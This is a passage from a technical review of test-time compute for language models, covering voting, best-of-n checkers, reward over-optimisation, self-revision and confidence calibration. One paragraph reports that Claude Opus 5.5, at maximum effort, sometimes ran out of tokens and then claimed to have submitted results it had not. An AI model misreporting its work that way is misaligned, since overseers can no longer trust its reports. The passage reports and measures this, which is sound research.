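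In *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to overturn a wrong majority. Each sample includes an answer and five claims the answer depends on. In a second request, they give the same model only the problem and the claims, and have it check each claim for a decisive flaw. Each sample's vote is then weighted by s⁵, where s is the share of its claims in which the model found no such flaw.

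In the worked example, five of eight samples gave 4,193,821 and three gave the correct answer, 2,851, so an ordinary vote would pick the wrong number. If the check refuted two claims in each wrong sample, each of those samples would have a weight of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, for a total of 0.39. The three correct samples would have a total weight of 3 if none of their claims were refuted.

Xu and colleagues compared a method that uses 32 samples and 32 checks with a plain vote over 64 samples. On one mathematics competition, the method raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.8% and used a third more tokens than the vote. On another, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 77.5% to 82.2% and used 37% fewer tokens. When the vote was wrong but at least one of GPT-OSS-20B's samples was right, the method recovered the right answer in about 37% of cases on average, and in 16% to 48% depending on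 the test and the number of samples.

These accuracies are averages over eight full runs, so they show that the method is more accurate but not that it returns the same answer each time. The method also can't find an answer that no sample contains. Checking claims could replace one kind of consistent error with another, since the model may repeatedly overlook its own mistakes.

### Best-of-n with a perfect checker

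Best-of-n needs only one right answer among the samples. The probability of getting one is pass@n, 1 − (1 − p)^n, which researchers also call coverage. A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies a formal proof, finds the right answer whenever one exists. Accuracy then equals coverage. For a task with p = 0.3:

| Samples | Accuracy | Two reruns agree on right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 58% |
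| 2 | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 95% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Agreement dips at two samples and then rises quickly. A vote could not do this if the wrong runs all gave the same answer, because that answer would get 70% of the votes. A perfect checker can reject it however often it appears.

Repeated sampling attracted much interest after Brown and colleagues studied it in 2024. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), they found that a small model with many attempts could match or beat a larger one.

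A whole test improves more slowly than one task. Roberts and colleagues show that putting a test's average accuracy into the coverage formula gives too high a figure, because extra attempts add little on tasks the model already solves and nothing on tasks it can never solve. They represent the spread of success rates across tasks with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Average coverage is then

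1 − B(a, b + n) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the average success rate is 30%, but most tasks are either very easy or very hard. Ten attempts solve 62% of the tasks at least once, compared with 97% in the table above. A hundred attempts solve about 81%, and a thousand about 90%. The remaining tasks fail on nearly every rerun, so even with a perfect checker, some tasks fail consistently.

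### Checkers that make mistakes

Most checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. A test suite may omit an important case, and a language model may find a faulty argument convincing. Suppose the checker accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, and the system keeps sampling until the checker accepts something. On each attempt, the system accepts a right answer with probability pt and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The accepted answer is therefore right with probability

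pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so allowing more of them cannot raise the accuracy of accepted answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in 2024 about programs that pass an incomplete set of tests. For a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the results are:

| Success rate of one attempt | Accepted answers that are right | Two reruns agree on right or wrong | Average attempts |
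|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 67% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 8% | 85% | 9.3 |

The checker accepts right answers 9 times as often as wrong ones (t/f = 9), so an accepted answer has 9 times the odds of being right that an unchecked one has. This works well on tasks the model can often do. On the hardest tasks, nearly every accepted answer is wrong, because the system keeps generating wrong answers until the checker accepts one. For 99% of accepted answers to be right when the model is right 30% of the time (p = 0.3), the checker could accept only about one in every 260 wrong answers.

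Resampling also makes the compute needed per request less predictable. In the first row, the average request takes about three attempts, but 3.6% take more than eight. On hard tasks, a long search is also a sign that the accepted answer may be wrong.

Combining the two methods can help. At p = 0.3, the system could collect five accepted answers and take a vote among them. This takes about 15 attempts on average and is right at least 94% of the time if accepted answers are independent. However, if a test suite lacks the one case that exposes a bug, it will accept that bug every time. Where the bug is common, several accepted programs may contain it, and the vote will return it consistently.

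A similar rule can make a language-model judge stricter. In the proof-judging study, each judge assessed the same proof three times, and the proof passed only if all three verdicts were favourable. This raised GPT-OSS's accuracy from 85.1% to 88.8% and Gemma's from 81.0% to 84.9%, because both tended to pass too many proofs. DeepSeek's accuracy did not exceed that of its best single run, because it was already balanced. Requiring unanimity removes occasional false passes, but a flawed proof still passes if the judge misses the flaw every time.

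### Too many samples for a reward model

Best-of-n samples n answers, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers raises the highest score, but that score may be higher than the answer deserves, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on school arithmetic rose and then fell as n increased. A common explanation is that larger samples are more likely to include answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and its scores for such answers are unreliable.

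In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) argue that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Average scores matter most when there are few samples, but the highest scores matter most when there are many, so whichever group of answers, right or wrong, has the more widely spread scores then tends to win.

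Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If μ_c is above μ_w but σ_w is above σ_c, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right. The right answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula then gives an n* of about 7. Best-of-n is right about 65% of the time with five samples, 45% with 100 and 21% with 1,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.25 instead, n* would be about 3,000. A small difference in the reward model can therefore determine whether drawing 100 samples helps or hurts.

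In the first example, repeatability falls and then rises as the number of samples grows. Two reruns are both right or both wrong about 54% of the time with five samples, 50% with 100 and 67% with 1,000. Repeatability is highest at 1,000 because the system has become consistently wrong. Someone who increased the number of samples until reruns agreed could therefore choose the least accurate setting.

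The decline isn't inevitable. If right answers' scores are more widely spread than wrong answers' scores, accuracy rises towards 100%, though much more slowly than with a perfect checker. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Yano and colleagues derive the same four and show that the change from one sample to two doesn't predict what happens at large n. That change depends on whether a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, while the result at large n depends on the highest scores.

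They also propose a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are right. The method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far, assumes that the one with the higher average represents right answers, and estimates n* from the curves. This depends on the reward model giving right answers higher scores on average. If a common wrong answer to a problem gets high scores, the method will label the curves the wrong way round.

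In the mathematics results from Lin and colleagues, using a reward model to choose among six answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 2.1 points over a single answer, while voting raised it by 7.6. On programming tasks, the reward model beat the vote by 0.7 to 2.2 points for all three models tested. This is consistent with voting being difficult for programs, because correct solutions seldom look alike.

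### Why an agent cannot simply vote on its actions

Voting and best-of-n both require several finished attempts, and the system must be able to discard all but one. If an airline's AI agent issues a refund during an attempt that isn't chosen, the airline has to recover the money.

Copies of an agent can vote on a decision before one of them acts on it. Five copies of the airline agent could read the same conversation and policy, vote on whether to approve the refund, and leave one copy to carry out the decision. This suits work in which one identifiable decision matters most. It doesn't help with an error that all five copies inherit, such as an earlier failure to ask the customer a question.

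Voting on a whole plan is harder because long plans rarely match. If an agent makes its most common choice at each of ten steps with probability 0.9, it follows the most common plan only 35% of the time. Voting at each step avoids this problem but multiplies the number of model calls. Five sampled next steps may also all be reasonable but belong to five different plans.

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (*Actions Speak Louder than Words*, 2026) tested voting on sequences of tool calls such as searching, calculating and translating. They ran each of 300 tasks ten times and compared a vote over five runs with a vote over the other five. Voting raised the similarity of the two sequences by 0.078 for one model and 0.071 for another, on a scale where 1 means identical. Single runs of Gemma-3-27B at the same temperature had a similarity of about 0.76, so much variation remained after voting.

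The software in that experiment recorded the tool calls without executing them. In real work, the result of each call affects the next, so an agent cannot settle a complete plan in advance. A search may return nothing, or a customer may mention a second booking. The agent then has to make a new plan for a situation the vote did not cover.

Best-of-n works for agents as it does for written answers when each full attempt can run in isolation. For example, several coding agents can each change their own copy of a program, and a developer can keep the version that does best on a test suite. The result still depends on the quality of the tests. An agent on the phone with a customer can't make several separate attempts at the same call, and a simulated customer may not respond as the real one would.

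## Does revising an answer settle it or unsettle it?

Revision settles an answer when a reliable check stops the model from changing right answers. If the model relies only on its own judgement, each round corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong, so individual answers can keep changing after the average score has levelled off.

### Three ways to make a model revise

The simplest way to revise an answer is to ask the model to review it, sometimes after the model has written a separate critique. Revision also requires a choice about how much earlier work to pass on to the next round. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, warn that replaying every earlier attempt makes the text longer each round, while simply asking the model to try again can lose useful partial results. They have the model write a short new summary for each round.

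Outside feedback gives the model information it did not produce, such as a failed test, a search result or a user's remark that the answer is wrong. Agents that check more of their work at high effort often get this kind of feedback, because some of their checks involve running programs.

Forced continuation, which Ghosal and colleagues used, adds only the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop.

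### Movement between right and wrong

The earlier example of repeated checking is one case of a simple model, in which each round corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If A is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy after it is

A(1 − b) + (1 − A)a.

If each round of revision corrects a wrong answer with probability a and makes a right answer wrong with probability b, accuracy approaches a/(a + b) over many rounds, wherever it started. With a = 0.2, b = 0.05 and a starting accuracy of 60%, accuracy rises to 65% after one round and 74% after four, and approaches 80%. Once accuracy levels off, 8% of the tasks still change in each round, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong.

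Whether revision makes reruns agree more or less depends on how repeatable the first answers were. If every task starts with a 60% chance of success, the chance that two runs are both right or both wrong rises from 52% to 68% over many rounds of revision. But if the model always gets the same 60% of tasks right at first, one round lowers this agreement from 100% to about 82%, and further rounds lower it towards 68%. Accuracy after each round is the same in both cases.

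*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and tests it on eight models and eight datasets. With a and b measured in a single round, the formula closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. The models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are now old.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that only the latest answer matters. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, but a system that keeps the whole conversation may behave differently. Using one a and one b for a whole test also assumes that the tasks are alike. Suppose half the tasks have a = 0.4 and b = 0, and the other half have a = 0 and b = 0.1. The first round again raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. Accuracy then peaks at about 68% after three rounds and falls towards 50%, as the answers to half the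 tasks become permanently right and the rest permanently wrong, so that reruns eventually agree on every task. Differences this extreme would have shown in the five-round curves, but milder ones might not have.

### When to stop

The stopping rule determines which of these answers the user receives. The table uses a = 0.2, b = 0.05 and, for every task, a 60% chance that the first answer is right.

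| The system stops | Right answers | Two reruns agree on right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 60% | 52% |
| After 4 rounds | 74% | 61% |
| After 10 rounds | 79% | 67% |
| When a round leaves the answer unchanged | 65% | 55% |
| When a perfect checker accepts, or after 4 rounds | 84% | 73% |
| When a perfect checker accepts, or after 10 rounds | 96% | 92% |
| When a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers accepts | 86% | 76% |

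If revision stops at the first unchanged answer, it ends after 1.1 rounds on average. A round of revision leaves a wrong answer unchanged 80% of the time (assuming that answers that stay wrong stay the same), so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

With a perfect checker, b no longer matters because right answers never go back for revision, and 96% of tasks have a right answer after ten rounds. Without one, a researcher who counts a task as solved if any round produced the right answer will also get 96%, but a user who receives the tenth-round answer will get a right one only 79% of the time.

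A similar problem affected early research on self-correction. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some reported gains had depended on feedback based on the correct answers. Huang and colleagues (2023) showed that without such feedback, the models of the time often failed to improve their answers to reasoning questions.

### s1 and the word "Wait"

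In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with reasoning copied from a Google model. They shortened its reasoning by cutting it off at a limit and lengthened it by appending "Wait". Accuracy rose with reasoning length, much as it did for OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, so extra reasoning looked easy to add.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested the two controls separately on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Lower length limits reduced accuracy in all four models, including two that had no training on long reasoning. Each model exceeded its highest limit on fewer than 10% of problems. Most of the rise in accuracy at higher limits is therefore a return to normal as the limit stops cutting the model off.

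Appending "Wait" did much less. s1's accuracy stayed fairly steady at first, then rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to one problem. Answers could also change without affecting the score. After the first "Wait", s1 solved only one of two particular problems, and after the second it solved only the other.

Wu also ran four other models three times each, although one of DeepSeek-V3's runs produced nonsense and did not count.

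| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first and second "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85%, 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 86%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70%, 82% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 99%, 98% |

The largest gain was three more right answers in 90 attempts. Most answers didn't change, and DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would re-check its answer and then repeated itself. Its reply after the second "Wait" matched its previous reply word for word in 87% of cases. Raising the temperature to about 2 reduced the repetition but cut Qwen2.5-72B's initial accuracy to 1.7%.

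*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) seems to contradict this, but it measures whether a model recovers from mistakes planted in its own text. On that test, appending "Wait" raised an updated DeepSeek-V3 from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost level with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. This shows that "Wait" can greatly raise a, the chance of correcting an error, but the benchmark contains no right answers to spoil, so it cannot measure b. In ordinary use, the model starts with some right answers and some wrong ones.

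### How often models spoil right answers

Stav and colleagues had five models review their own answers without outside help. One task, SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The others included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Dividing their published counts by the number of answers that were wrong or right at first gives a and b:

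| Model and task | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 79% → 93% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 35% → 47% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 29% → 32% | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 81% → 82% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11% → 14% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34% → 35% | 16% | 27% |

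(The BBEH rows cover the questions without answer options.)

Accuracy rose in every row, even where the model changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained on BBEH because it started with far more wrong answers than right ones. Its accuracy there would level off at about 37%, according to the formula. It got few answers right on HLE, and many of those were probably lucky guesses, which it would tend to lose by guessing again.

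In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better by revising them. Accuracy fell most on easy questions. In about 70% of the answers that got worse, the main cause was that the model had wrongly identified an error.

Reasoning models also revise answers before they finish. *AhaPro* (2026) examined Chinese picture puzzles on which a model reached an answer during its reasoning and then checked it. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong, which is close to the rates in the worked example. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected only 20 of 203 wrong answers and changed 4 right ones to wrong.

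### Reviewing compared with answering again

If a revised answer is better than the first, that doesn't show the review helped, because a second attempt from scratch might have done as well. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models, including DeepSeek-R1, either revise their answers or answer again from scratch, ten times each way.

MalAlgoQA has 709 multiple-choice questions about the reasoning behind mathematics answers. Revision lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on them from 82.9% to 80.9% and made no significant difference for four other models. On questions about the timing of events, revision raised Claude's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8%. That gain is statistically significant, although the paper's text reports no significant gains.

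When the models estimated the star rating for a film review, revision increased all five models' mean squared error by 8% to 29%. The prompt asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may have encouraged needless changes. A neutral prompt reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Revision can sometimes reduce a model's uncertainty without outside information, although Tao and colleagues conclude that it cannot. A SAT formula contains everything needed to check a solution, and the models in Stav and colleagues' experiment corrected half or more of their wrong answers with no outside help. More computation can work out what a question already implies, but it helps much less where checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding one, as *MatSciBench* found in materials science.

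### What outside feedback changes

Tao and colleagues also told the models whether each MalAlgoQA answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. The models then kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, so b fell almost to zero.

The effect on wrong answers was less impressive. With four options, a model that rules out its wrong first choice and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o corrected only 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B about 17%. The weaker models benefited mainly because the feedback kept them from changing right answers.

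The word "wrong" alone is about the least informative feedback possible. A failed software test can also show which input caused the failure and what the program returned, which should make the answer easier to correct. Tests, unlike answer keys, are also available in real work. But a checker that accepts some wrong answers also makes them final, as the last row of the stopping table shows.

### Revision against parallel sampling at equal cost

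Revision can be a better use of tokens than independent attempts when the model has learned to criticise its own work. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write, judge and repair programs, and tested it on 456 difficult competition problems.

After each attempt, the model judged its program eight separate times. If all eight verdicts were favourable, it stopped. Otherwise it received one of the unfavourable verdicts and tried again. The parallel version used its tokens to write independent programs, then chose one using the same kind of verdicts.

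| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | about 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Revision, up to 16 rounds | about 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 parallel attempts, each with up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision was ahead at every budget tested, but its accuracy levelled off at about 55%, and only adding parallel attempts raised it further. The system returned the program with the most favourable verdicts. In a tie it chose the earlier program, because later rounds sometimes make a correct program incorrect. All the feedback came from the model, so the experiment doesn't show what real test results would add.

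In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) report a larger advantage for sequential attempts, where each builds on the last. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, either sequential or independent. The sequential attempts led to higher accuracy in 43 of 45 comparisons. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

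The token cap probably explains part of that gap. A parallel attempt that needs 10,000 tokens can never finish, whereas a sequential one can continue from the previous attempt. The gap was mostly much smaller on graduate-level science questions, such as 74.8% against 73.7% for Kimi-K2 with six attempts. The published figures also conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024, the score for six sequential attempts is 66.7% in the main results, but no higher than 56.7%, the same as the parallel score, under any of the seven voting methods listed separately.

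Madaan and colleagues drafted several answers in parallel, summarised them and revised from the summary. For the same waiting time, this beat a single long chain of reasoning by 11% on AIME 2024 and 9% on AIME 2025, but waiting time doesn't count the extra tokens used by the parallel drafts. *CoRefine* (2026) used far fewer tokens than a vote of 512 samples and was more accurate in six of eight settings. However, a vote that large is easy to beat on token use, since Xiao found that 512 samples were hardly better than 128.

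### Whether reruns agree after revision

The available evidence on reruns is indirect. Tao and colleagues ran two newer models five times on MalAlgoQA. For GPT-5.2, revision lowered mean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1% and raised its standard deviation across runs from 0.35 to 0.75 points. For GPT-5-mini, the standard deviation rose from 0.27 to 0.50 points. By the calculation used earlier for scores on repeated runs, two reruns of GPT-5.2 would differ in whether they answered correctly on about 2% of questions before revision and 8% after, compared with about 1% and 4% for GPT-5-mini. Both models became less repeatable, but five runs are too few to rule out chance.

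Feedback seems to have made Llama 3.1 405B's results more consistent. Over ten runs, its accuracy had a spread of 1.2 points after it reviewed its own answers without feedback and 0.4 points after it learned which were right. If those are standard deviations, reruns disagreed on about 20% of questions without feedback and 2% with it. The difference was smaller for Mistral Large and absent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

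Unaided revision can also give fairly stable results. *LUCID* (2026) found that one round of self-correction raised accuracy from 79.0% to an average of 85.3% over four runs of 1,000 items, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. That suggests two runs would disagree on about 3% of items. The runs appear to have started from the same first answers, so this estimate leaves out any variation in those answers. It could also be several times too low because it comes from only four runs.

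More rounds of revision don't necessarily make separate attempts agree. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had four small models make eight attempts at each mathematics question and revise each attempt four times. Afterwards, the eight answers still differed on 80% to 97% of questions, though a single different answer was enough to count as disagreement. In one geometry problem, an attempt reached the right answer by the second round, kept it in the third and lost it in the fourth. Five of the other seven attempts were right, so a majority vote still gave the correct answer.

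To test this directly, researchers would generate ten independent first answers to each of several hundred tasks, revise each answer over several rounds and record every intermediate version. They would also revise one of the first answers to each task ten separate times, to separate the variation that revision adds from the variation already present in the first answers. One group would revise with real test results and another without them, while a third would use the same number of tokens on fresh attempts and a vote. If ten revisions of the same answer differed as much as ten fresh answers, revision would amount to sampling again. If agreement among the revised answers rose by more than the gain in accuracy alone would produce, revision would be settling the answers.

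## Does more compute help a model tell when it is wrong?

More compute helps most when the extra work can expose the mistake, for example when the model can run another experiment. When the model lacks a fact it needs, or the question has no answer, longer reasoning often doesn't help and can make the model more likely to give a wrong answer. Recognizing mistakes matters because a system that makes them can still be dependable if it flags them for someone to check.

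### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination means that the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the seven right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence in each of the three wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
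| Average confidence (accuracy is 70%) | 70% | 96% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.24 |

P is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find its three wrong answers. A user could catch all three of Q's mistakes by rechecking every answer with confidence below 95%, even though Q is badly overconfident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. P scores slightly better here, although Q's confidence is more useful once someone has found the right cutoff.

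Calibration can also improve without the model getting better at telling when it is wrong. If a model always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, it becomes perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties by showing each agent its own record of a finished task and asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks from τ-bench, but not on the general-assistant tasks from GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. One possible reason is that the simulated airline customer's replies give clues about whether the agent has succeeded, while the open web gives no such feedback.

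They suggest that better training has reduced overconfidence. Rising accuracy would have had a similar effect, as in the example above. They also compared different models, so their results can't isolate the effect of compute. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models than in others, but its comparison has the same limitation.

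### Answering only above a threshold

A system can use its confidence to decide when to stay silent, which researchers call selective answering. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested how selective answering changes with the reasoning budget in two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. The models attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, set using s1's cut-off and "Wait" controls.

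The system's confidence in an answer was the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, calculated by adding their log-probabilities. If an answer had three tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the confidence would be 0.94. The system answered only if its confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

With no confidence threshold, accuracy rose with the compute budget. With a high threshold, the models answered few problems at small budgets and more at large ones, but their accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell. Average confidence in right answers rose with the budget, even as the number of right answers grew.

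Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and silence earns nothing, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). Jurayj and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1 and 20 points, for which the break-even chances are 0%, 50% and 95%. These invented figures for 30 problems show how the penalty can reverse the verdict on a larger budget:

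| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with no threshold | 12 | 18 |
| Problems answered above the threshold | 10 | 18 |
| Right answers among those | 9 (90%) | 15 (83%) |
| Score with the threshold, losing 1 point per error | 8 | 12 |
| Score with the threshold, losing 20 points per error | −11 | −45 |

With a 1-point penalty, answering everything would score −6 at the small budget and 6 at the large one, so the threshold helps at both. In the real experiment, a threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores under this penalty. With the threshold, DeepSeek-R1-32B also scored much higher than s1-32B at larger budgets, although the two were about equal when they had to answer everything. DeepSeek-R1-32B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

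The experiment shows that a larger budget can make selective answering more useful, but it used only 30 problems. Some of the low confidence at small budgets probably came from cutting the model off before it reached an answer, and an unfinished solution is easier to detect than a finished but faulty one. The method also needs token probabilities, which users of many commercial models can't get.

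### Stated ranges in current models

The best evidence on current models comes from a laboratory physics experiment. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure how a plate of unknown material conducts, stores and loses heat. The agents could run four heating experiments of their own and fit the data with a simulator. They then reported each property with a range they were 95% sure contained the true value.

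In 38 of the tasks, the simulator left out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate, so its best fit could look excellent and still give the wrong properties. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true values on these tasks. A calibrated agent's ranges would contain them about 95% of the time.

| Model | Settings compared | Ranges containing the truth | Median output tokens |
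|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low → default | 80% → 99% | 2,800 → 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | default → max | 94% → 100% | 3,300 → 19,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | default → xhigh | 62% → 97% | 3,500 → 47,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | default → max | 56% → 89% | 2,700 → 86,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | default → max | 49% → 90% | 7,400 → 95,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | thinking off → on | 39% → 45% | 8,200 → 12,200 |
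| Gemma 4 31B | thinking off → on | 22% → 21% | 800 → 8,200 |

The newer Claude models improved greatly, while the older Claude model and Gemma hardly changed. Longer output alone did not produce the gain. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, but its ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time.

The improvement came mainly from better estimates. At the default setting, Opus 5.5's estimates were typically off by about 17% and Astra's by about 0.2%, although their ranges were similarly wide. Nothing changed when the Claude 5.5 models were told to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong. Opus 5.5 noticed the problem more often with more effort, naming the missing physics in 35% of runs at the default setting, 65% at high and 92% at xhigh. At the default, it usually pooled data that the simulator could not explain, but at max effort it nearly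 always based its answer on a single dataset.

Maximum effort also produced a new kind of failure that the model did not flag. In 33 of 198 runs, Opus 5.5 reached the experiment's token limit without submitting its results, and in 16 of those it claimed that it had submitted them. When Weston and colleagues reran the 33 with twice the limit, Opus submitted results in 22. All the tasks are variations on one physics problem, and most of the higher settings had only one run per task, but the gains for the newer Claude models are far too large to be due to chance.

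The gains were much smaller in forecasting. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the real figure 90% of the time, for quantities such as the 2025 silver shortage. From low to high effort, the share of ranges that did contain it rose from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 scored 77% at low effort, 78% at medium and 76% at high. Changes of two or three points could be chance, and no model came close to 90%.

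*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant overall trend with effort. Four of nine models changed significantly, but not all in the same direction. Ranges that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so at most 44% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the outcome, as long as it gives a wide enough range. But while the physics agents could compare their simulator with new measurements, a forecaster has no similar way to discover that its range is too narrow.

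### Facts the model does not know

Longer reasoning has even less to work with when a model must recall an obscure fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the reasoning length of 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without web access. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

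More reasoning rarely raised accuracy consistently and often increased the share of questions answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that an event happened "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure". On SimpleQA, the model's eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. Zhao and colleagues describe the high-effort answer as appearing earlier, but it probably came after more reasoning, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long. A larger share of the reasoning did follow the answer at high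 effort, which fits their view that the model became more confident in a guess by continuing to reason about it.

By contrast, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Again, the models had mostly changed how willing they were to answer. In about nine out of ten cases where an error disappeared, the model had declined to answer instead of finding the right fact.

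Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain the limited gains. If a fact can't be inferred from the question, further computation by the same model can't add information about it. Reasoning may still help the model retrieve something it learned in training, and a web search would remove the limit.

Other studies from 2025 found that confidence rose with reasoning length. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), models became more confident on questions that they answered wrongly at every reasoning level. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 points for o3-mini from low to high effort and by 2 points for Claude. Jurayj and colleagues found that confidence in right answers rose too, so the effect on discrimination depends on whether confidence rises more for right answers or wrong ones.

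*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements grew from 6% to 21.3% when its thinking budget rose from zero to 384 tokens. The model had to estimate how confident human experts were in each statement, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the model can recognise its own errors.

### Questions that have no answer

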